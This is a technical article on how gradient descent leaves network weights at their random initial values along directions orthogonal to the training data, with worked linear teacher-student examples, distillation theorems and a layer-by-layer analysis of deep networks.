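# Gradient descent and the span of its gradients: what a trained student network learns outside its training data

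## What gradient descent changes in a network and what it leaves alone

Gradient descent trains almost every modern neural network. It starts with random values for the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), measures the network's error on a set of training examples, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats the last two steps, often many thousands of times. Each shift is a combination of vectors computed from the training examples. If none of these vectors ever has a component along some direction in parameter space, gradient descent never moves the network along that direction, and the network keeps its random starting value there.

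This leftover randomness is mostly invisible on data like the training data, but it can determine the output on other inputs. The effect is easiest to study when one network, the student, learns by copying the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can match the teacher on every training input and still differ from it elsewhere, and in simple cases one can calculate the difference exactly.

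### The update rule

Put all the parameters of a network into one long list $\theta$, the parameter vector. A network with a million parameters is then a single point in a space of a million dimensions. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on an input $x$, and suppose for simplicity that the output is one number. The loss $L(\theta)$ adds up the errors over the $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, for instance the squared errors $(f_\theta(x_i) - y_i)^2$. Its gradient $\nabla L$ is the vector of derivatives with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

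$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$, the step size or learning rate, is a small positive number.

The chain rule shows what the gradient consists of:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n e_i \, \nabla f_\theta(x_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is a plain number, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example $i$. For squared error it is $2(f_\theta(x_i) - y_i)$. The vector $\nabla f_\theta(x_i)$ records how the output on $x_i$ would respond to a nudge in each parameter. At any given step the target $y_i$ enters only through $e_i$, so it affects how far and with which sign the parameters move, while the inputs fix the available directions. Adding up $T$ steps from the initial weights $\theta_0$ gives

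$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^n e_{i,t} \, \nabla f_{\theta_t}(x_i).$$

Every term on the right-hand side is a multiple of a gradient at a training input. Stochastic gradient descent, the common variant that uses a few random examples at each step, leaves some terms out of the sum but adds no new kind of term. For linear models, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that neither the step size nor the choice of examples at each step changes the final weights, as long as training reaches zero error.

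The span of a set of vectors is everything one can make by adding multiples of them. The total movement of the parameters lies in the gradient span, the span of all the gradients that training computes. In the simplest case, a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient of the output with respect to $w$ is the input $x$, whatever the weights are. The gradient span therefore lies inside the data span, the span of the training inputs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that training on $n$ examples searches a space of at most $n$ dimensions, however many weights the model has. In a network with several layers, $\nabla f_{\theta_t}(x_i)$ also depends on the current parameters, so the available directions shift during training and the gradient span can grow with every step. This causes most of the difficulty in extending the linear result to real networks.

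Any vector $v$ splits in exactly one way into a part inside a given span and a part at right angles to it. The first part is the orthogonal projection of $v$, like the shadow a stick casts on the floor when the light is straight overhead. If $P$ is the projection onto the data span and $I$ is the identity, a linear model's weights split into $Pw$ and $(I-P)w$. Gradient descent changes $Pw$ and leaves $(I-P)w$, the frozen component, at its initial value. In *Direction Matters*, Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020) write out the updates for plain and stochastic gradient descent and reach this conclusion for both.

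### A student with two weights

Suppose, for example, that a student computes $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and a teacher of the same form has weights $(3, -1)$. Every training input lies on the horizontal axis, so $x_2 = 0$. The student's randomly chosen starting weights are $w_0 = (0.5,\ 0.8)$.

The student trains on the single input $(1, 0)$ with squared error and $\eta = 0.1$. The teacher outputs 3 and the student 0.5, an error of $-2.5$, so the gradient is $2 \times (-2.5) \times (1, 0) = (-5, 0)$. The first weight rises from 0.5 to 1.0, then to 1.4, and converges to 3 as the error shrinks by a fifth at each step. The second entry of the gradient is always zero because the second coordinate of the input is zero, so the second weight stays at 0.8 and the student converges to $(3,\ 0.8)$.

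This student now agrees with the teacher everywhere on the axis, including at $(50, 0)$, far from any training example. At $(1, 1)$, the teacher outputs 2 and the student outputs 3.8. A second student that started with $w_2 = -0.4$ would output 2.6 there, with the same perfect training score. At $(0, 1)$, the first student outputs 0.8, the same as before training. More training steps or more examples on the axis would not reduce these errors.

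Training leaves the weights unchanged along a direction, which coincides with a single weight only when the data line up with the axes. Suppose instead that the training inputs lie on the diagonal, all multiples of $(1, 1)$. Both weights then move by equal amounts, so the difference $w_2 - w_1$ keeps its initial value of 0.3. The student ends at $(0.85,\ 1.15)$. It matches the teacher on the diagonal, but at $(1, -1)$ it outputs $-0.3$, as it did before training, while the teacher outputs 4.

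A single training input slightly off the line is also enough to end the freeze and let gradient descent reach the second direction, though this may take a very long time. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved the linear case exactly and found that a network learns along each direction at a speed proportional to how strongly the training inputs vary along it (an eigenvalue of the input correlation matrix). It therefore learns nothing along directions with no variation, and an ordinary training run may hardly change the weights along directions with very little.

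### Teachers, students and unfamiliar inputs

Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) analyse a version in which the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's graded outputs on a set of inputs (a probability such as 0.83 instead of a yes or no). Advani and Saxe use "teacher" and "student" a little more broadly, with a randomly drawn function as the teacher that generates the training data, possibly with noise. Both set-ups are useful here because the teacher has an output for every input, so the student can be compared with it even on inputs absent from training.

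A linear student can start with all its weights at zero, and then its frozen component is zero too. Phuong and Lampert point out that in a network with several layers, starting at zero makes the gradients vanish, so training never starts. Practitioners therefore give deep networks small random starting weights. Any component of the weights that training doesn't change keeps its random starting value, which differs from one student to the next.

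*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses the usual statistical definition of off-distribution data, which is data drawn from a distribution other than the training one, and notes that the training objective by definition does not determine performance on such data. The two-weight student shows that this definition covers different cases. The input $(50, 0)$ is very unlike the training inputs but lies inside their span, and the student's output is exactly right. The input $(1, 0.5)$ is close to a training input but has a part outside the span, so the frozen weight affects the output. For a linear model, only the part of an input outside the span causes errors.

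### Many networks fit the same data

In the two-weight example, every pair $(3, w_2)$ fits the training data perfectly, so the solutions form a vertical line. Overparameterised models, which have more parameters than training examples, normally have many solutions like this. Fitting a linear model means solving $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns. When $d$ exceeds $n$ and the inputs are linearly independent, there are infinitely many solutions, and adding any vector orthogonal to the data span to one solution gives another.

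Large networks have at least as much freedom outside their training data, since a perfect training score seems compatible with almost any behaviour there. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories. With the correct labels and no explicit regularisation (added measures against overfitting), it fitted the training set perfectly and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. With random labels, it also fitted the training set perfectly but classified only 9.78% of the test images correctly, about what guessing achieves.

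So the starting point and the optimiser together determine which solution training reaches. Plain gradient descent on the two-weight student reaches the point on the vertical line nearest to where it started. Other optimisers, such as adaptive ones that rescale each parameter's update separately, can reach different solutions to the same problem.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the practical effects in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models scored about equally well on new data from the training source, but their results diverged on tests of other conditions. Unsuitable training data alone would not explain this divergence, because it should make all the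 models fail in the same way.

The selection remains hard to predict. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group, a small and fully understood algebraic object. They build their answers from the group's irreducible representations (its elementary algebraic components), but which ones a network uses varies with the random seed and is, Levine writes, "still something we discover after the fact."

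Implicit bias is the study of which solution an optimiser tends to reach. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) traces the linear result to a 1996 work by Engl and colleagues. Interest revived after 2016, when the random-label experiments showed that counting parameters could not explain why networks generalise. Vardi's survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), covers the research that followed. Most of that research tries to explain why the selected solution works well on new data from the same source. Some of it treats the frozen part as a nuisance. *Minnorm training* (2018) argued that initial weights which persist indefinitely harm generalisation, and proposed an algorithm to shrink the frozen part away.

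### Three claims about freezing

The natural assumption is that a student keeps its initial value in a direction that no training input constrains. This assumption combines three separate claims, which have quite different support.

For linear models, the claim is a theorem about the entire weight vector. The frozen component, $(I-P)w_0$, keeps its initial value throughout training. Because the output is linear in the weights, the student's output on an input $x$ is the sum of what it learned inside the data span and $(I-P)w_0 \cdot x$. Advani and Saxe describe "a frozen subspace in which no learning occurs" and conclude that the initial weights can affect performance no matter how long training runs.

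Gradient descent also leaves weights exactly unchanged in deep networks, but only some of them. A unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input $x$ by its own weight vector, so the gradient for that vector is always $x$ times a number that depends on the layers above. If a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the weights leading out of it never receive an update. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) builds its proofs on this fact, for networks trained without regularisation on data confined to a subspace.

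The network's output outside the data span can still change during training, because the frozen first-layer weights feed into units and later layers that training has altered. One experiment by Melamed and colleagues is close to the two-weight example. They trained all layers of a network on seven labelled points that lie on a line in the plane. The boundary between the two classes passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line, and it was further away when the initial weights were smaller. Real data fit the assumption only roughly. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 153 directions account for 95% of the variance and the other 631 share the remaining 5%. Along a direction with a little variance, the weights still change, but slowly.

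The loosest claim, an empirical one, is that training barely changes the parameters along many directions in the full parameter space, whichever layer those directions belong to. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, trained a network with one hidden layer and 4,810 parameters on small images of digits, and computed how the final parameters depend on the initial ones. Along roughly 3,000 directions, training left a small shift in the initial parameters almost unchanged in size and direction. The parameters also moved little along these directions, which the paper calls the bulk.

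Shifting the trained weights along the bulk had virtually no effect on predictions for ordinary test digits, but on images of white noise it affected predictions about as much as shifts in any other direction. So the bulk directions do affect what the network computes, but only on inputs unlike the training data. The measurement comes mainly from one very small network, and "almost unchanged" leaves room for small movements that a theorem would rule out. When Belrose and Scherlis trained on white noise instead of digits, the bulk nearly disappeared, as one would expect if it exists because digit images leave so many directions unused.

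## A linear student: the exact result

For a linear student that copies a linear teacher, a few lines of algebra give the final weights and the error on every possible input. If training converges, both depend only on the teacher, the initial weights and the span of the training inputs. For a given span, the number of examples and the step size have no effect.

### Where training ends

Suppose the student computes $w \cdot x$, the teacher computes $w_* \cdot x$, and inputs have $d$ coordinates. The student trains with squared error on $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, starting from $w_0$. The targets are the teacher's outputs, so the student's error on $x_i$ is $(w - w_*) \cdot x_i$. Each gradient step then acts on the gap between the two weight vectors as follows:

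$$w_{t+1} - w_* = (I - 2\eta A)(w_t - w_*), \qquad A = \sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ is symmetric, so it has $d$ mutually orthogonal eigenvectors. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, every step multiplies the gap by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is positive and the step size is below $1/\lambda_{\max}$, this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, and the gap shrinks to nothing. If $\lambda$ is zero, the factor is 1 and the gap stays as it was. Since $v^\top A v = \sum_i (v \cdot x_i)^2$, the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the directions orthogonal to every training input. Training therefore closes the part of the gap inside the data span and leaves the rest:

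$$w_\infty - w_* = (I-P)(w_0 - w_*), \qquad \text{or} \qquad w_\infty = w_0 + P(w_* - w_0).$$

The student starts at $w_0$ and moves towards the teacher only within the data span. It ends at $Pw_* + (I-P)w_0$, which combines the component of the teacher's weights inside the span with the component of the student's initial weights outside it.

A shorter argument assumes convergence and covers more loss functions. All updates lie in the data span, so $(I-P)w_\infty = (I-P)w_0$. If training reaches the minimum of a loss that is smallest only when student and teacher agree on every training input, then $(w_\infty - w_*) \cdot x_i = 0$ for all $i$, which means $Pw_\infty = Pw_*$. Adding the two parts gives the same formula. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) makes the first half of this argument for a broad range of losses.

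*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives the squared-error version in a study of what a model loses when it trains on one task after another. A linear model fits each task to convergence, starting from the solution to the previous one, and a single weight vector $w_*$ fits all the tasks. Training on each new task projects the gap $w - w_*$ onto the directions orthogonal to that task's inputs. (In the paper, $P$ denotes this projection, the reverse of the convention here.) A projection never lengthens a vector, so the model never moves further from $w_*$, even when it gets worse at an earlier task.

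### The error on a new input

Subtracting the teacher's output from the student's gives the error on any input $x$:

$$w_\infty \cdot x - w_* \cdot x = x \cdot (I-P)(w_0 - w_*).$$

Applying the projection to the input instead gives the same error. The trained student's error on $x$ is the difference between the untrained student and the teacher on the part of $x$ outside the data span. As with the two-weight student, the error is zero on every input inside the span, and on an input orthogonal to it the output is still $w_0 \cdot x$.

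To predict average performance on a new distribution of inputs, one needs the second-moment matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ of those inputs. It records how large they typically are in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_\infty \cdot x - w_* \cdot x)^2\big] = (w_0 - w_*)^\top (I-P)\,\Sigma\,(I-P)(w_0 - w_*).$$

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses the same expression for students that start at zero. The expression depends on the training inputs only through $P$ and on the new inputs only through $\Sigma$. A change of distribution is therefore harmless if the new inputs stay in the span of the training inputs, but it causes large errors if they have large components outside that span, in directions where student and teacher started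 far apart.

Usually $w_0$ is random. If its entries are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, averaging over starting points splits the error in two:

$$w_*^\top (I-P)\Sigma(I-P) w_* \; + \; \sigma^2 \, \mathrm{tr}\big[(I-P)\Sigma\big].$$

The first term comes from the teacher's weights outside the span, which no student can learn from these inputs. The second comes from the student's random initial weights there. Making the initial weights smaller reduces only the second term.

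### Copying probabilities

Phuong and Lampert proved the corresponding theorem for distillation between linear classifiers. Teacher and student both turn $w \cdot x$ into a probability with the sigmoid function $g(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and the student minimises the cross-entropy between its own probabilities and the teacher's. The gradient is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(g(w \cdot x_i) - g(w_* \cdot x_i)\big)\, x_i,$$

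again a combination of training inputs. Their Theorem 1 treats gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps from $w_0 = 0$. With probability one, the student's weights converge to

$$\hat w = \begin{cases} w_*, & n \ge d, \\ X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w_*, & n < d, \end{cases}$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. The matrix in front of $w_*$ in the second line is $P$. A student with at least as many examples as input dimensions recovers the teacher exactly, and a student with fewer ends at the teacher's projection onto the data span.

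The proof first identifies the target. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so a probability such as 0.83 fixes the value of $w_* \cdot x_i$. The minimisers of the loss are therefore the weight vectors that agree with the teacher on every training input, and only one of them lies in the data span. Phuong and Lampert then show that training gets there. The loss is flat in directions orthogonal to the data, but inside the span it curves upwards at some minimum rate throughout the region that the weights can visit. This curvature makes the loss fall exponentially with time. It also bounds the squared distance from $\hat w$ by a constant times the loss, so the weights converge too. (For linear networks with several layers, where the weights can't start at zero, they prove that the student ends close to the same point if it starts close enough to zero.)

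The version for an arbitrary start is recent. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, keep the same teacher, student and loss but let the student start anywhere. They first show that the weights stay in $w_0 + \mathrm{span}(X)$, a copy of the data span shifted to pass through the starting point. Their Theorem A.8 then gives the limit as

$$\hat w = w_0 + P(w_* - w_0),$$

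the same end point as for squared error. The printed proof carries over a step that holds only for a zero start, since it places both the current weights and the limit inside the data span itself. The repair is easy, because the argument needs only their difference to lie there, and it does. (One also has to replace the loss at zero by the loss at $w_0$ when bounding the region that the weights can visit.)

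Dang and colleagues offer the theorem to explain experiments in which language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters train on mathematical solutions written by larger models. The experiments compare training on solutions to which the student already assigns high probability with training on solutions to which it assigns low probability. They don't measure whether any component of the weights stays frozen, so they neither confirm nor contradict the theorem.

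### Shape and colour

Suppose a student is trained on objects with three features. The first is shape (1 for round, −1 for square), the second is colour (1 for red, −1 for blue), and the third is another property that is 0 throughout training. All the round training objects are red and all the square ones are blue, so the only training inputs are $(1,1,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0)$. The teacher has weights $w_* = (2, 0, 1)$, so its output doesn't depend on colour. The student starts at $w_0 = (0.2, -0.4, 0.5)$.

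The data span is the line through $(1,1,0)$. The initial gap is $w_* - w_0 = (1.8,\ 0.4,\ 0.5)$, and projecting it onto this line averages the first two entries and deletes the third, which gives $(1.1,\ 1.1,\ 0)$. The student therefore ends at

$$w_\infty = (0.2, -0.4, 0.5) + (1.1, 1.1, 0) = (1.3,\ 0.7,\ 0.5).$$

| Input | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
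| Round and red, $(1,1,0)$ | 2 | −0.2 | 2 |
| Round and blue, $(1,-1,0)$ | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Round, no colour, $(1,0,0)$ | 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Red, no shape, $(0,1,0)$ | 0 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Third feature alone, $(0,0,1)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The student matches the teacher on round red objects. On a round blue object, the teacher gives 2, but the student still gives 0.6, its answer before training. The training set includes many round objects and many blue ones, but the shape and color features always have the same value, so the round blue input $(1,-1,0)$ is orthogonal to every training input.

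When two cues always occur together, the training data determine only the sum of their weights. Here training raises both weights equally until their sum reaches the required 2. The difference between the weights, which determines the student's output when the cues conflict, keeps its initial value of 0.6. The student's colour weight rises from −0.4 to 0.7, although the teacher doesn't depend on colour. Adding a single round blue object to the training set would, with enough training, make both weights correct.

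The student's final gap is $w_\infty - w_* = (-0.7,\ 0.7,\ -0.5)$. If shape and colour vary independently in a new population and the third feature remains 0, the second-moment formula gives an expected squared error of $0.7^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.98$. A direct count gives the same result, since half of the objects have matching shape and colour and no error, and the other half have a squared error of $1.4^2 = 1.96$.

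The equal split depends on the scale of the features. If colour took the values 3 and −3 instead, every update would be a multiple of $(1,3,0)$. The colour weight would move three times as far as the shape weight, and it would be multiplied by an input three times as large. Colour would therefore account for nine tenths of the change in the student's output.

Deep networks do not treat equally predictive cues equally either. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), image classifiers were trained on data where shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. In every architecture tested, one of the two cues was much easier to read out of the trained network than the other. In AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, colour was easier to read out than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The weaker cue was sometimes even harder to read out than from an untrained network.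 The linear model explains why the training data do not settle which cue a network learns, but it does not predict which cue will dominate in a deep network.

The example also shows that a companion result by Dang and colleagues is wrong. They consider a student whose weight vectors are restricted to a subspace $\mathcal F$, and state that it converges to $w_0 + P_{X_\mathcal F}(w_* - w_0)$, where $P_{X_\mathcal F}$ projects onto the part of the data span visible within $\mathcal F$. For a student that can represent only colour, their formula gives a final colour weight of 0, the same as the teacher's. But the teacher's output on a round red object is 2, which this student can reproduce only with a colour weight of 2. A student that lacks the teacher's cue puts the entire effect on whatever correlated cue it has. The proof fails because it replaces the inputs by their projections, while the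 teacher still computes its labels from the full inputs.

### Starting from zero

A linear student that starts at zero has no frozen random weights, so it ends at $Pw_*$. Of all the weight vectors that fit the training data, this one has the smallest norm (Euclidean length). Any solution can be written as $Pw_* + v$, with $v$ orthogonal to the data span. By Pythagoras, its squared norm is $\|Pw_*\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, which is smallest when $v = 0$. *Fit without fear* (2021) instead starts with a solution that has a part outside the span, and shows that removing that part leaves the fit intact and makes the vector shorter.

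From any starting point $w_0$, gradient descent finds the solution nearest to $w_0$, as Evron and colleagues note. The smallest-norm solution is the special case where $w_0$ is the origin. Gradient descent doesn't actively shorten the weights, and *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) calls it regularisation only in the weak sense that training doesn't increase the frozen component.

Adding a small penalty, $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weights, makes each training step of size $h$ multiply the component of the weights outside the span by $1 - 2h\lambda$, so this component decays towards zero. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that gradient descent with this penalty converges from any starting point, and that for small $\lambda$ the distance between its limit and the smallest-norm solution is at most proportional to $\lambda$.

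Starting at zero amounts to guessing that the teacher's weight vector has no component outside the span of the training data. This is a sensible guess if nothing is known about the teacher there and positive and negative weights are equally likely. A random start is worse on average, by the trace term in the formula above. Phuong and Lampert checked this on the MNIST digits 0 and 1. They computed the solution that a student reaches from zero on 100 training images, then added random vectors orthogonal to those images, up to 90 times as long as the solution's weight vector. All the resulting students fit the training data equally well, but those with longer random components generally disagreed with the teacher more often on test images.

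They also bounded the disagreement for new inputs from the training distribution when $n < d$. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that a random input makes an angle of at least $\theta$ with the line along the teacher's weight vector. For any angle $\beta$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, the expected probability that student and teacher choose different classes is at most

$$p(\beta) + p(\pi/2 - \beta)^n.$$

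The first term accounts for new inputs close to the teacher's decision boundary. The second is the probability that none of the $n$ training inputs lies close enough to the teacher's direction. If no inputs fall near the boundary, the first term vanishes for a suitable $\beta$ and the bound shrinks exponentially with $n$. A student can therefore classify new inputs from the training distribution well long before its training data span the whole space. The bound does not apply to inputs from other distributions.

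Its proof uses the fact that, when the student starts at zero, adding a training input never increases the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. Phuong and Lampert call this property strong monotonicity. Extra correct data can still make the student's predictions worse on inputs unlike the training data, and even on ordinary test inputs.

Raghunathan and colleagues give a three-dimensional counterexample that also works with the shape-and-colour teacher $(2,0,1)$. A student that starts at zero and trains on $(0,0,1)$ alone ends at $(0,0,1)$. Its colour weight happens to be exactly right, and its shape weight is off by 2. If the training input $(1,1,0)$ is added with its correct label, the student ends at $(1,1,1)$, with both weights off by 1. Its distance from the teacher falls from 2 to about 1.41. But if shape and colour are uncorrelated in the test inputs, with second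 moments $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the expected squared error changes from $4\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, which is an increase if $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$.

Minimizing the norm treats all directions equally, but test inputs may vary more in some directions than in others. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so that test inputs vary equally in every direction, correct extra data never increase the error of a student that starts at zero.

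Redundant features can also change what "zero outside the span" means. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) study a target $\theta_* \cdot z$ that depends on core features $z$, and a spurious feature $s = \beta_* \cdot z$ that adds no information. In one of their examples, $\theta_* = (2,2,2)$, $\beta_* = (1,2,-2)$, and the only training input is $z = (1,0,0)$, where $s = 1$ and the target is 2. Without the spurious feature, the smallest-norm weights are $(2,0,0)$. With it, the smallest-norm weights become $(1,0,0)$ on the core features and 1 on $s$, and their norm is smaller than before.

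Substituting the definition of $s$ shows that the second model effectively uses weights $(2,2,-2)$ on the core features. Its second weight is exactly right, even though it had no data on that feature, but its third is off by 4, compared with 2 in the first model. Removing the spurious feature therefore hurts on inputs that vary mainly in the second feature and helps on those that vary mainly in the third. Khani and Liang's general condition compares $\theta_*$ and $\beta_*$ through the matrix $(I-P)\Sigma(I-P)$, which also appears in the error formula. The condition involves the teacher's weights outside the data span, so the training data alone are not enough to check it.

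### Hard labels

So far the student has copied numbers or probabilities, but often it gets only the teacher's decision, such as "round" or "square". Suppose the labels are $y_i = \pm 1$ and the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets all the training examples right. With the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y_i w \cdot x_i})$, doubling the weights of a correct classifier always reduces the loss. No finite weight vector minimizes the loss, so gradient descent has no end point for the projection formula to describe.

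Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens. From any starting point, and with a small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest one that satisfies $y_i \hat w \cdot x_i \ge 1$ for every example. It defines the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. The reason is that the examples closest to the boundary have by far the largest losses late in training and dominate the gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the two cases: the maximum margin picks out one classifier among the many that fit separable data, much as the smallest norm does in linear regression.

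Soudry and colleagues conclude that the limiting direction does not depend on the initial weights, unlike in least squares. This is correct, but $(I-P)w_0$ itself does not change during training, because every gradient is still a combination of training inputs and so the weights grow only inside the data span. This component becomes negligible only relative to the rest of the weights.

In the shape-and-colour example with hard labels, $\hat w$ is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$, which gives 0 on a round blue object. The student's output on that object stays at 0.6 throughout training, so the initial weights alone decide the object's class.

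If an input has even a small part inside the span, the growing component eventually determines the predicted class, but this can take many steps. For example, the input $(-0.9,\ 1,\ 0)$ is a slightly faded square that is red. The frozen difference between the weights contributes −0.57 to the output, and the trained part contributes 0.05 times the sum of the first two weights, so the predicted class flips only when this sum exceeds 11.4. With the loss summed over the two training inputs and a step size of 0.25, the sum grows roughly as $\log t$, and the flip takes about 90,000 steps. The flip makes the prediction wrong, because the teacher goes by shape and classifies the input as square.

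Soudry and colleagues saw similarly slow growth in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, although their theorem doesn't cover a full deep network. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last layer's weights only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. In a training run of ordinary length, the initial weights may still make up a sizeable part of the final weights.

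### More examples than dimensions

The interesting case, $n < d$, is arguably rare in practice. MNIST, for example, has 60,000 training images and only 784 pixels per image. By Phuong and Lampert's theorem, a linear student with that many examples should recover the teacher exactly, regardless of its initial weights.

The theorem's condition is stated as a number of examples because the theorem assumes that the inputs have a probability density over the whole $d$-dimensional space, so $d$ random inputs are linearly independent with probability one. The general formula uses the projection $P$ instead of the number of examples. A million copies of $(1,1,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0)$ span only one direction. Real images violate the density assumption in the same way when some pixels are black in every training example, or when two features are always equal. Then $P$ is not the identity, however many examples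 there are.

The objection is correct when the inputs span the space. A linear student then matches a linear teacher everywhere, if it trains for long enough to learn the directions in which the inputs vary little. If the teacher is not linear, the student usually can't fit more than $d$ examples perfectly. With squared error, it then converges to the least-squares fit inside the data span, and any component of its weights outside that span keeps its initial value.

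For most modern models, however, $d$ should count features or parameters rather than pixels. The same algebra applies to a model that is linear in its weights but computes many fixed features from each input, and $d$ is then the number of features. Evron and colleagues point out that it also applies approximately to networks so wide that their parameter gradients hardly change during training. The gradient of the output with respect to all the parameters then replaces the input $x$, and $d$ is the number of parameters, which often far exceeds the number of training examples.

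## Networks with several layers: which weights stay at their initial values

A network with several layers is not linear in its weights, so the projection formula for a linear student doesn't apply to it as a whole. But each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and part of the linear argument works for each matrix separately. The result is exact in the first layer, because its inputs are the training data, which never change. The inputs to later layers are the outputs of earlier ones, which change during training.

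### The gradient of one layer

Suppose a fully connected layer receives a vector $h$ and computes $a = Wh + b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$ is a bias vector. The network applies a nonlinear function to $a$ and passes the result to the next layer. Let $\delta = \partial L / \partial a$ be the error signal, which measures how the loss on one example changes with each entry of $a$. It depends on everything after this layer, including the later weights, the loss function and the target.

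The weight $W_{jk}$ affects the loss only through $a_j$, and $a_j$ changes by $h_k$ for every unit of change in $W_{jk}$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $W_{jk}$ is therefore $\delta_j h_k$, and the whole gradient matrix is $\delta h^\top$. Adding up the examples, one step of gradient descent makes the changes

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i h_i^\top, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i.$$

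In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) point out that this form holds for any fully connected layer, and that a different activation function or loss changes only the value of $\delta$. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) write out the same identities for every layer and a whole batch of examples. They use these identities to reconstruct private training images from gradients, which can work because each row of the gradient matrix is a linear combination of the layer's inputs.

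In the first layer, $h_i$ is the training input $x_i$. Row $j$ of $W$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, and each step adds a combination of training inputs to it. Every row thus moves only within the data span. If $u$ is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then

$$Wu = W_0 u$$

at every moment of training. The number of layers, the activation functions, the loss and the labels make no difference to this, and training need not converge. The argument does need plain gradient descent, and a first layer in which every unit has its own adjustable weight for every input coordinate.

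Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020) proved in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* that greater depth cannot make up for the restriction. Their inputs are the $d$ rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, with the sign of each row flipped at random. The target is always the same coordinate of the input, so a single weight of 1 on that coordinate would solve the problem. But after $k$ examples, any network with a fully connected first layer and rotationally symmetric initial weights has an expected squared error of at least $1 - k/d$, averaged over all $d$ inputs. Each unseen input is orthogonal to every training input, and the network can do no better on it than predict zero, which gives a squared error of 1.

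Warmuth and colleagues contrast this with a sparse network that computes $\sum_i u_i^2 x_i$, whose expected error falls roughly as $\log d / k$. The gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i x_i$, so each step rescales the input coordinates by the current weights before adding them, and the updates leave the data span. In this network, a weight is certain to keep its initial value only if its input coordinate is zero in every training example.

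### Biases and convolutions

A bias behaves like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so training changes a unit's weights and bias together only within the span of the extended inputs $(x_i, 1)$. If $u$ is orthogonal to every $x_i$, then $(u, 0)$ is orthogonal to every extended input, so the component of the weights along $u$ stays at its initial value even when the unit has a bias.

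Training can leave a combination of weights and bias at its initial value even when it changes each of them. Suppose one pixel is white, with value 1, in every training image. Its weight and the unit's bias then receive identical updates, so the difference between them keeps its initial value. The training images determine only the sum of the two, as with the shape and colour weights of the linear student. When a new image has a black pixel there, the unit's response depends on how that sum is split between the weight and the bias, a split set by their random initial values.

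A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The filter's gradient sums contributions from all positions in all images. Saha and colleagues show that updates to the filter therefore lie in the span of the image patches it passes over. If the layer uses ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, only the patches that activate the filter contribute.

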